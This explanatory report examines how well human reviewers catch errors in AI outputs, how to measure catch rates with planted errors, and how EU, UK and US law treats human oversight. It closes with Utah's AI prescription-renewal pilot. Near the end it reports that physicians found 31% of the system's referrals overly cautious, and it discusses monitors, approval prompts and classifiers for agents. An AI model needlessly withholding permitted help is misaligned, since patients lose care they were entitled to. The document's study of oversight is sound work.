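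Part of the advantage also came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model's support made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis of all cases that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

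The clearest practical lesson is that a long list of possible diagnoses can look complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists given a list of five therefore stopped looking for diagnoses that were not on it. Such a list might seem the safest format because doctors learn to compare several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. The formats were wrong on different cases, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

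### What training changes

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen things that help or hinder a reviewer, and training is the only one they connect with all four conditions. The evidence that training works is much weaker than this suggests. In the 2025 Pakistani trial, planted errors still misled the trained physicians. According to *Trust or Verify?*, their course covered what models can do, how to write instructions and how to evaluate output.

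The physicians in the 2026 trial also needed at least ten hours of training to take part, and the warning signals still improved their scores. Other measures can therefore help even trained reviewers. Like the 2025 trial, this one had no untrained group, so it did not measure the effect of the training itself.

The content of reviewers' training probably matters more than its length. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training became better at identifying them later. Demonstrations in which the tool is always right may make them worse at this. In the mammogram experiment from *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and readers then accepted many of the wrong ones that followed.

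Buçinca and colleagues also cite medical studies in which prompting doctors as they made a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias in advance. An office should probably give its caseworkers a short course based on the model's past mistakes, and not expect a general course on AI to keep them alert a year later.

### Measures with less direct evidence

Several other measures make sense given the causes of empty review, but researchers have not properly tested them on people who check language models.

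Planting errors and telling reviewers afterwards what they missed should help, because reviewers see errors more often, which keeps them readier to object, and get feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. Under the threshold formula for rare errors, if a reviewer only tries to be right as often as possible, raising the share of faulty drafts from 1% to 5% would cut the share of errors missed from 90% to 68%, while false alarms would rise from 0.05% to 0.7% of correct drafts. Real reviewers adjust less than the formula predicts.

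Capping the number of items each reviewer handles would give them enough time to check each one properly. In two studies, software reviewers and testers of coding agents let more through as their workload grew, but neither study tested whether limiting the workload improved the catch rate.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and teaching them to recognise signs of fatigue. They base this on general research into attention, not on trials with people who supervise AI. One drawback of rotation is that a caseworker who takes over halfway through a complicated claim has to learn its history.

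Mitchell and colleagues also want deployers to preserve reviewers' skills, for example through regular practice without the tool. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to think that unaided skill can fade, but they don't show how much practice would prevent this or whether practised reviewers catch more errors. Practice certainly lets the office see how well its staff perform without the model.

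Showing source documents beside the output has better indirect support because it makes checking easier. The reviewer should see the relevant passage, not just a reference to it, because people often treat a citation as proof. Showing sources helps less with omissions. A highlighted payslip confirms the income figure but gives the caseworker no reason to look for a disability letter missing from the summary.

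A second reader can catch what the first one misses, though usually less than a simple calculation suggests. If two caseworkers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 16%. Now suppose half of the errors are easy, so that each caseworker misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 70%. Each still misses 40% overall, but both miss 25%. Ghanem writes this as

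P(error escapes) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where b is the chance that a case produces an error, t is the chance that the checker misses it, and the covariance is positive when the same cases are difficult for both. The same logic applies to two checkers. In a classic experiment that he cites, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A second caseworker who sees the first one's verdict will be less independent still.

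A second model that points out possible errors is cheaper than a second person and doesn't get tired. But models from different suppliers tend to make the same errors, and Ghanem cites evidence that this overlap grows as models get more capable. Reviewers may also assume that anything the second model doesn't flag is correct. An ordinary program is better at catching some errors. It can compare every amount in the summary with the office's payment records, and it isn't prone to a language model's errors.

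### How a deployer can measure its own catch rate

None of these remedies has a reliable effect that a deployer could simply assume, so it needs to measure what its own reviewers catch. Suppose the benefits office reviews 3,000 summaries a month. It could proceed as follows:

1. A specialist collects mistakes that the model has really made and builds 30 planted errors like them. They should include omissions as well as wrong figures, and some should be minor and others serious.
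2. The office mixes them into a month's ordinary work, spread across reviewers and times of day. At about one in a hundred summaries, they barely change how often reviewers see an error. Staff know that tests take place but not when.
3. The software holds every planted case, so that a missed error can't affect a real family.
4. For each case, the office records who reviewed it, how long it took, how many cases the reviewer had already done that day, whether they opened the source documents and what they changed. A catch counts only if the reviewer blocked the summary or fixed the planted error. Editing another sentence doesn't count.
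5. A specialist also rereads a random sample of ordinary summaries, both approved and changed, to estimate false alarms and find real errors that got through.
6. Reviewers get no feedback until the month is over, since feedback may change the rate that the office is trying to measure. After that, the office can tell reviewers about each planted error straight away.

If reviewers catch 21 of the 30, the estimated catch rate is 70%. The true rate could easily be anywhere between 51% and 85%.

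| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 30 | 21 | 51% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% |
| 300 | 210 | 64% to 75% |

Whether 30 is enough depends on the decision. In the decision rule's worked example, review becomes worthwhile at a catch rate of 20%, and the application becomes worth using at 70%. This result is clearly above the first threshold but could be on either side of the second. The office would lose about 4 per summary at the low end of the interval (51%) and gain about 3 at the high end (85%), so it still wouldn't know whether to keep the tool. If reviewers caught 80 out of 100, the interval would start at about 71%, just high enough to show that the tool is worth keeping.

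These intervals assume that each planted error is an independent test. They should be wider than the table shows if the same two people review all thirty errors, or if the errors are thirty versions of the same mistake. Ten errors per person are also far too few to rank caseworkers, which is another reason not to use the results for discipline.

Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones. Ghanem proposes comparing a checker's miss rates on the model's own errors and on planted ones. Suppose the caseworkers correctly fixed 30 real errors that month and approved 2,900 summaries, and a specialist finds 3 errors in a random 300 of the approved summaries. That suggests the caseworkers missed about 29 real errors, or 49% of the total, compared with 30% of the planted ones. The ratio is about 1.6, so the planted errors were probably too easy to notice. But with only 3 errors in the sample,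 the number missed could be from 6 to 84, so the office would need several months of such samples before relying on the ratio.

The office can test a remedy by giving it to a random half of the reviewers and planting the same errors in both groups' work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, it needs about 93 planted errors per group. At 30 planted errors a month across both groups, that would take about six months.

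## What does the law ask of the human reviewer?

Lawmakers have regulated human review in three ways. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design certain systems so that people can supervise them. Data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California give people extra rights when software makes an important decision about them and no human takes a real part. An Illinois law on therapy reserves some decisions for licensed professionals and forbids them to leave those decisions to AI. None of these laws requires a benefits office to find out how many errors its caseworkers catch, though it could do so within months.

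Each approach has a weakness. A supervisor can have every tool that the AI Act prescribes and still not check the system's output. A firm can try to escape a rule that applies only when no human is involved by employing someone to approve everything. A ban is harder to evade, but lawmakers have to name the forbidden decisions in advance.

### The AI Act's duty to design for oversight

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the provider (the company that develops the system) and Article 26 to the deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. It can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

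AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, reproduces Article 14 in full. The article lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies them to the caseworker from the previous section, who checks a language model's summaries of benefit claims.

| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | For the caseworker |
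|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that the model sometimes counts one-time payments as monthly pay |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that she may accept a figure just because the system produced it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | See which payslip the income figure came from |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Correct the figure, with effect on the payment |
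| (e) | Intervene or bring the system to a safe halt | Stop the batch when several summaries are wrong |

Most of the list concerns the overseer's knowledge and power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision mentions quotas or time per case, although a high quota or too little time can make oversight ineffective even when the reviewer has everything else. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the Act does not specify how much.

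The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do especially serious harm.

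### Which applications count as high-risk?

An application can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because it is part of a regulated product. The listed uses fall into areas such as education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The regulated products include medical devices and toys. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

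Most everyday language model applications are therefore outside Article 14. Coding agents that work on ordinary business software and chatbots that handle refunds are not on the list. A tool that drafts replies to patients may be covered, depending largely on whether the law treats it as a medical device. Tools that rank job applicants or assess benefit claims are much more likely to be covered.

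The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions on 19 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives examples from recruitment. A tool that writes job descriptions can be exempt if a human has chosen the qualifications, but it is high-risk if it generates them itself. A tool that checks adverts for discriminatory wording is not high-risk. A tool that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision.

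A deployer cannot take an application out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. The guidelines also treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This applies to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as well, so a company cannot avoid the classification by splitting a hiring agent into harmless-looking parts.

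Systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision are exempt. According to Mayer Brown, a system that points a person to relevant data could qualify, but one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" and does not. A program that highlights the payslips in a forty-page benefit claim might therefore be exempt, but one that concludes that the family earns too much probably would not be.

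Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the exception, which rests on the assumption that a human who receives support still makes the decision. Automation bias can lead that person to adopt the system's output as the decision. The provider also judges whether the exception applies before the product goes on sale, and no authority checks that judgement in advance. Since Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, an exempt provider has no duty to make anyone aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider the Article 14 safeguards before they claim the exception.

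Under the draft guidelines, if a provider markets a general-purpose tool without excluding high-risk uses, the tool's intended purpose includes those uses, so the whole system counts as high-risk. The provider of a general office assistant therefore has good reason to state in its terms that customers may not use it to select staff.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, applicable since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay is meant to leave time for technical standards and other support. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still under development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, and the Commission's guidelines on classification were a draft in late July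 2026.

Mayer Brown also notes that operators of high-risk systems already in service before these dates come under the rules only if the system's design later changes significantly. A résumé-ranking tool that an employer installs in 2027 and never changes could therefore remain exempt. Developers of language model applications often replace the underlying model, which might count as a significant change. It is unclear whether the new dates also apply to operators that are public authorities.

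### Can anyone enforce a duty of awareness?

Article 14 names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the legislative history to explain why automation bias is the only one named. They make several objections to how the Act handles this bias.

The duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls mainly on the wrong party. Article 14 places it only on providers, who control the interface and the instructions. But people become biased at work, where deployers control the workload, the training and the surroundings. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that one can read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26, though the text does not state it.

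Awareness is also a state of mind, so a provider may conclude that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier think a warning that changes nothing should not satisfy Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective. Their interpretation seems better, but no court has to accept it. The evidence on catch rates gives them some support, since doctors who had learned to evaluate a model's output critically still followed many of the errors planted in it.

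Even if a court agreed, someone would have to prove that bias had occurred. A caseworker who approves one wrong summary may have been biased or may have made a mistake. Evidence from many decisions is usually needed to establish bias, and recreating the working conditions in an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could study the reviewers' instructions and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

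People may also disagree about the correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. An employer has ten applicants of each sex, and the tool invites three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The employer could reasonably consider so small a difference fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios, so it is unclear whether an overseer who accepted the tool's list made an error.

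Planted errors would solve part of this problem. The office knows the correct answer because it inserted the mistake, and it gathers many decisions before any dispute arises. Planted errors would not help much with contested judgements about fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing each oversight scheme as a possible gold standard but expect lawmakers to find it too costly to require everywhere. For an office that handles 3,000 summaries a month, thirty planted cases would add little work. AESIA's non-binding guide lists "forced error" among its measures for awareness, which appears to be a similar idea.

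Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would also cover other biases, including people's tendency to reject a program's advice after seeing it make a mistake. At present, a provider worried about Article 14 has a reason to make overseers too suspicious, for example by displaying doubts about every output. The false alarms would then harm the deployer and the people affected.

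### Rights that depend on the absence of a human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to both language models and simpler programs when they process personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application can qualify. There are exceptions, with safeguards, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

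In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber under this article and the related duty to inform people. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed those with low ratings, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary on the website of the EDPB, the EU's joint data protection body. Drivers could not earn money through the platform while they were locked out.

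Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's position that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. So the parties disagree about whether a human took part in the most serious decisions. The fine shows that having no reviewer can be expensive, but it doesn't establish how much a reviewer has to do.

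### How a token reviewer could defeat the rule

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score applicants and automatically rejects everyone below a threshold. Article 22 applies, so the employer needs one of the exceptions. Under the contract or consent exception, a rejected applicant can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. If the employer then hires someone to click "reject" on each low score without opening the application, a human has formally made the decision, so the applicant loses those rights. The token reviewer leaves the applicant worse off than an openly automated system would, because under that system the applicant could have asked for a real review.

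The Court of Justice of the EU limited this way of avoiding Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that the bank, not the agency, decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency would avoid Article 22 because the bank approved or refused the loan, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. By the same reasoning, a company that sells rankings of job applicants might be making automated decisions even if its customers' recruiters approve each rejection.

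Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a system can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still produce decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. A trained overseer who can override the system may still follow its score so closely that the score determines the outcome.

The SCHUFA test is hard to apply to accurate systems. If a system is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it almost as often as one who never opens a file. A court could not tell the two apart just by looking at how often they followed the score. It would have to ask what each reviewer looked at and how long the review took.

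In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in cases where Uber had removed drivers for alleged fraud. The EU authorities' guidance, quoted in a post by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires a human who intervenes to assess all the relevant data and to have the authority and capability to change the decision. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a commentary on the Uber fine, warns that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough.

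The applicant still has to find out whether a human really made the decision, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider this almost impossible for an outsider to prove. The applicant sees only a rejection letter, because the employer holds the time stamps that could show how the decision was made.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 and has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health information. Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

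The UK used to prohibit fully automated decisions, with exceptions, and now permits them with safeguards. This should give firms less reason to use a token reviewer, since most can now automate a decision openly if they offer the safeguards. But the safeguards cost money, so firms still have some incentive to hide the automation.

In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. People who designed the system do not count as reviewers, because they finished their work before any real decision arose. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* adds that occasional spot checks are not enough and that the reviewer must act before the decision takes effect. The ICO had already asked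 in earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, whether the reviewer had discretion to alter the result.

Applied to the five arrangements described at the start, the draft would probably have these results:

| Arrangement | Does it count as meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Yes, if a qualified person considers the case and can change the result |
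| Live monitoring | Probably not for decisions that take effect without anyone considering them |
| Escalation | Only for the cases that reach a person |
| Checking samples afterwards | No |
| Appeal | No, though it can serve as one of the required safeguards |

The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to issue the final guidance that summer, but no final version seems to have appeared. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

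### What British employers were doing

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* alongside the draft guidance, based on contact with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It mainly found that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy, many described their tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement in practice. The employers took part voluntarily, and those with the most to hide may well have chosen not to, so the finding does not show what share of all employers do this.

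The finding casts doubt on what firms report about themselves. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Another survey found that just 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings point to another explanation, that some firms classify a system as decision support even when people do little of the deciding.

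The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be making automated decisions about jobseekers. According to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the organisations committed to acting on its recommendations. This response was milder than the Dutch fine, and the commitments do not show that human reviewers have started reading applications.

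Agents raise the same problem, but faster. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations control them. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator cites human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging approach, alongside limits on the tools an agent may use. The regulator also accepts that notices and approval steps during a task may add friction. Testers rarely blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so limits on tools may well do more good than approvals.

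### Rules in two American states

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making set a test similar to the one in the UK's draft guidance, but California's is binding law. The regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The Cigna doctors who signed denials without opening patients' files would fail this test, regardless of their qualifications.

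Businesses that already use such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then tell people in advance that they use it and usually let them opt out. In some cases, a business can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision. A business can therefore satisfy the rules with a careful reviewer before the decision or, in those cases, a capable one afterwards.

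Illinois went further for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. It also bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for tasks such as preparing notes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

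Under the ban, the reviewer's attentiveness doesn't matter in conversations with clients, because there is no AI output to approve. AI may still draft treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves each one, but a therapist could sign without reading. Companies can also exploit a gap in the ban, since it may not cover a companion chatbot that nobody advertises as therapy. The ban harms people who cannot find or afford a therapist if the chatbot would have helped them.

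### What the laws leave unmeasured

None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate or requires deployers to measure their own. The AI Act requires providers to document how accurate a high-risk system is, but not how accurate the system and its reviewer are together. A provider can therefore document that a system is right 95% of the time without showing whether review raises that to 98% or lowers it to 93%. The laws also do not require deployers to count false alarms, although an applicant can lose a job through a needless rejection just as through a missed error.

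A reviewer could meet every condition in the California regulations or the UK draft and still catch only 15% of errors, like the weaker reviewer in the decision rule's worked example. An automatic check that stopped 90% of errors would not count as human involvement. These rules make sense if their purpose is to give people a human who listens to them and answers for the decision, but not if it is to prevent mistakes. Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, argues that oversight mandates can make flawed tools look acceptable.

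The AI Act's record-keeping rules could help close part of this gap. If high-risk systems log when a reviewer opened a case and what the reviewer changed, an authority can calculate review times and override rates from the logs alone. To estimate the catch rate, it would also need results from tests with planted errors or from an independent audit. Regulators could ask for those results alongside the accuracy figures that providers already have to document.

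## What can be done where human review does not work?

A benefits office that plants errors in its caseworkers' queue may find that the caseworkers catch a fifth of them, and that neither training nor a better screen changes this much. Keeping the reviewers anyway is the easiest response, since their presence satisfies most laws, but Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this can do harm, because a check that doesn't work makes it easier to adopt a system that should not be in use.

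### Green's argument

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He then asks whether people can meet these expectations.

A token reviewer is enough to get around a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials in most courts and welfare agencies are already free to override an algorithm, but the research Green reviews finds that people usually override algorithms badly. For instance, American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Texts that call for meaningful involvement also say the overseer should understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations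 more, and in experiments a risk score led people to give risk more weight than other considerations.

The second part of Green's argument is about what happens when people assume that oversight works. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough.

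Oversight also shifts blame onto lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green does not want to remove the reviewers and let the algorithms run alone. He wants agencies to justify in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, why they should use it at all. He would rule out some uses however accurate the tool is, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous tests:

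| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

An agency that wants to combine people and an algorithm must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with laypeople, because those experiments are quick and cheap, then with the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring it after launch. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has this role for surveillance technology.

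Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores, but later experiments with language models broadly support his doubts about reviewers. Researchers have tested his remedy less. A council with thirty technical reports on its agenda could approve them as mechanically as a tired caseworker approves summaries. Approval can also become outdated. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that developers update models after release and deployers change the documents a model draws on, so the system an inspector examined may not be the one running a week later. An agency would need fresh approval after any significant change.

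### Is a poor check better than none?

A reviewer who catches only 15% of errors can still be useful. In the heart sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants did better than the failing system alone but worse than people working without it. If an organisation cannot immediately switch off such a system, that improvement is a good reason to keep its reviewers. It does not justify adopting such a system, which is the decision Green is most concerned with.

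Another reply is that people may have a claim to a human decision even if a machine would decide more accurately. A mother who is about to lose her housing support may want to explain her situation to someone who can take it into account. Green cites work by Aziz Huq, who doubts that everyone should have a general right to a human decision, and by Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. Binns's argument seems convincing for such decisions. But the mother doesn't get a human decision if a caseworker approves the machine's verdict without reading her file. An office that takes her claim seriously would do better to give a real hearing to the people who need one than a nominal review to everybody.

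### What other safeguards can and cannot catch

Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot that answers the public's questions about what they can claim. It has thousands of conversations a day, so nobody can read each answer before it goes out. If it wrongly tells people they qualify, most of them lose only an afternoon filling in a form, because a caseworker decides the claim later. If it wrongly tells people they don't qualify, many will never apply, and the office will have no claim on file that could reveal the mistake.

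| Safeguard | In the chatbot | What it prevents or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower task | It explains rules but never tells people that they don't qualify | Direct wrong refusals | Misleading explanations |
| Technical limits | It cannot open or change anyone's file | Altered claims and leaked records | Bad advice |
| Reversible consequences | The first chat counts as the date of the claim | Money lost through delay | Losses of people who never return |
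| Automatic checks | A program compares amounts and deadlines with official tables | Wrong figures | Facts the user left out |
| Monitoring of totals | The office tracks how many users it sends to the claim form | Sudden changes that affect many people | Rare errors and errors present from the start |
| Outside audit | Testers pose as claimants whose entitlements they know | Faults that the office overlooked | Untested situations and later changes |
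| Appeal | Users can ask a caseworker to check an answer | Errors that users suspect | Errors that users believe |

Narrowing the task doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but most users want to know whether they qualify. If the office's chatbot won't tell them, some will ask a general chatbot that has none of these safeguards. Technical limits do little for an application that only answers questions. They matter much more for agents, even where a classifier has replaced the approval prompts, because they limit the damage from actions the classifier wrongly allows.

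An automatic check can confirm that a benefits office's chatbot quoted the right income limit for a household of two, but it can't detect that the user forgot to mention a disabled son. For benefits with simple rules, an ordinary program could calculate the entitlement, and the language model would only need to ask the questions and explain the result. That would prevent many errors that the office might otherwise want a reviewer to catch.

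The value of monitoring depends on what the office counts. Suppose 2,000 people a day ask about a benefit and the chatbot normally sends 70% of them to the claim form. By chance, that share would typically vary by about one percentage point from day to day, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01. If an update cut the share to 65%, the drop would be nearly five times the typical variation and easy to notice. But if the update wrongly turned away five carers a day, the share would fall by only 0.25 points, too little to notice. If the office counted carers separately and 50 of them asked each day, the same fault would cut their share from 70% to 60% and become noticeable within about a week.

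Schlicker and colleagues recommend this kind of tracking, including by subgroup. They think hospitals and developers are better placed to do it than doctors treating patients under time pressure. Somebody also has to act on the figures. FedScoop's opinion piece stresses that a named official needs the power to suspend a system, which a caseworker who notices a strange pattern seldom has.

Auditors can find errors that have been there since launch, because they know the right answers in advance. The office could rerun the auditors' test questions after every update, though developers may then tune the chatbot to those questions.

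Appeal is the weakest of these safeguards for this chatbot. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. The chatbot's users are in an even worse position because they have received an informal answer and have no decision letter to contest. Letting them save the conversation would at least give them evidence if they later asked for a backdated payment.

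For this chatbot, the best combination is probably a limited task, protected claim dates, a program that checks the figures and a set of test questions run after each update. The office's caseworkers could then decide claims and talk to people with complicated circumstances instead of skimming transcripts.

### The case for letting the system work alone

If a system does better alone than with a reviewer, as GPT-4 did on written medical cases, the reviewer costs money and makes the results worse. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who study AI in medicine, have argued that AI systems should handle some cases alone while doctors concentrate on others. Under Green's table, a trustworthy algorithm can also decide alone where little discretion is needed, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

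One objection is that tests differ from practice. Doctronic, an American company with an AI health assistant, supported its application to renew prescriptions in Utah with a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%, according to the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The company's two chief executives co-wrote the study. Diagnosing and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, and a clinician and a system can agree and both be wrong. The study found no hallucinations, but with 500 cases the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

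Critics also worry that nobody will notice if an unsupervised system gets worse. The heart sound experiment weakens this argument for keeping reviewers, since few participants mentioned the decline unprompted. Still, reviewers leave a record of disagreements that the deployer can count, and without reviewers somebody has to collect that evidence in another way.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether a deployer can remove the human in stages. Its pilot with Doctronic, announced in January 2026, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system looks up their latest prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in their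 health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers them to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

In the first phase of Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals itself and physicians review them afterwards. In the third, physicians check random samples. Healthesystems reports that the original plan was to review every decision for 250 patients in the first phase and for the next 1,000 in the second. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

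With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients would have meant little more than one case per drug. The state later tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement, but 250 is a small sample. If physicians found no dangerous renewals in it, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

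In May, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system recommended it. For every 1,000 requests, the system therefore recommended about 22 renewals that neither physician would have approved on the information available. The system referred the other 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

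These figures probably make the system look better than it is. A second physician looked only at cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first physician approved a bad renewal out of habit, the approval counted as a success. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. A more informative test would have physicians decide from the patients' answers before seeing the recommendation, and would include some unsafe renewals among the real ones.

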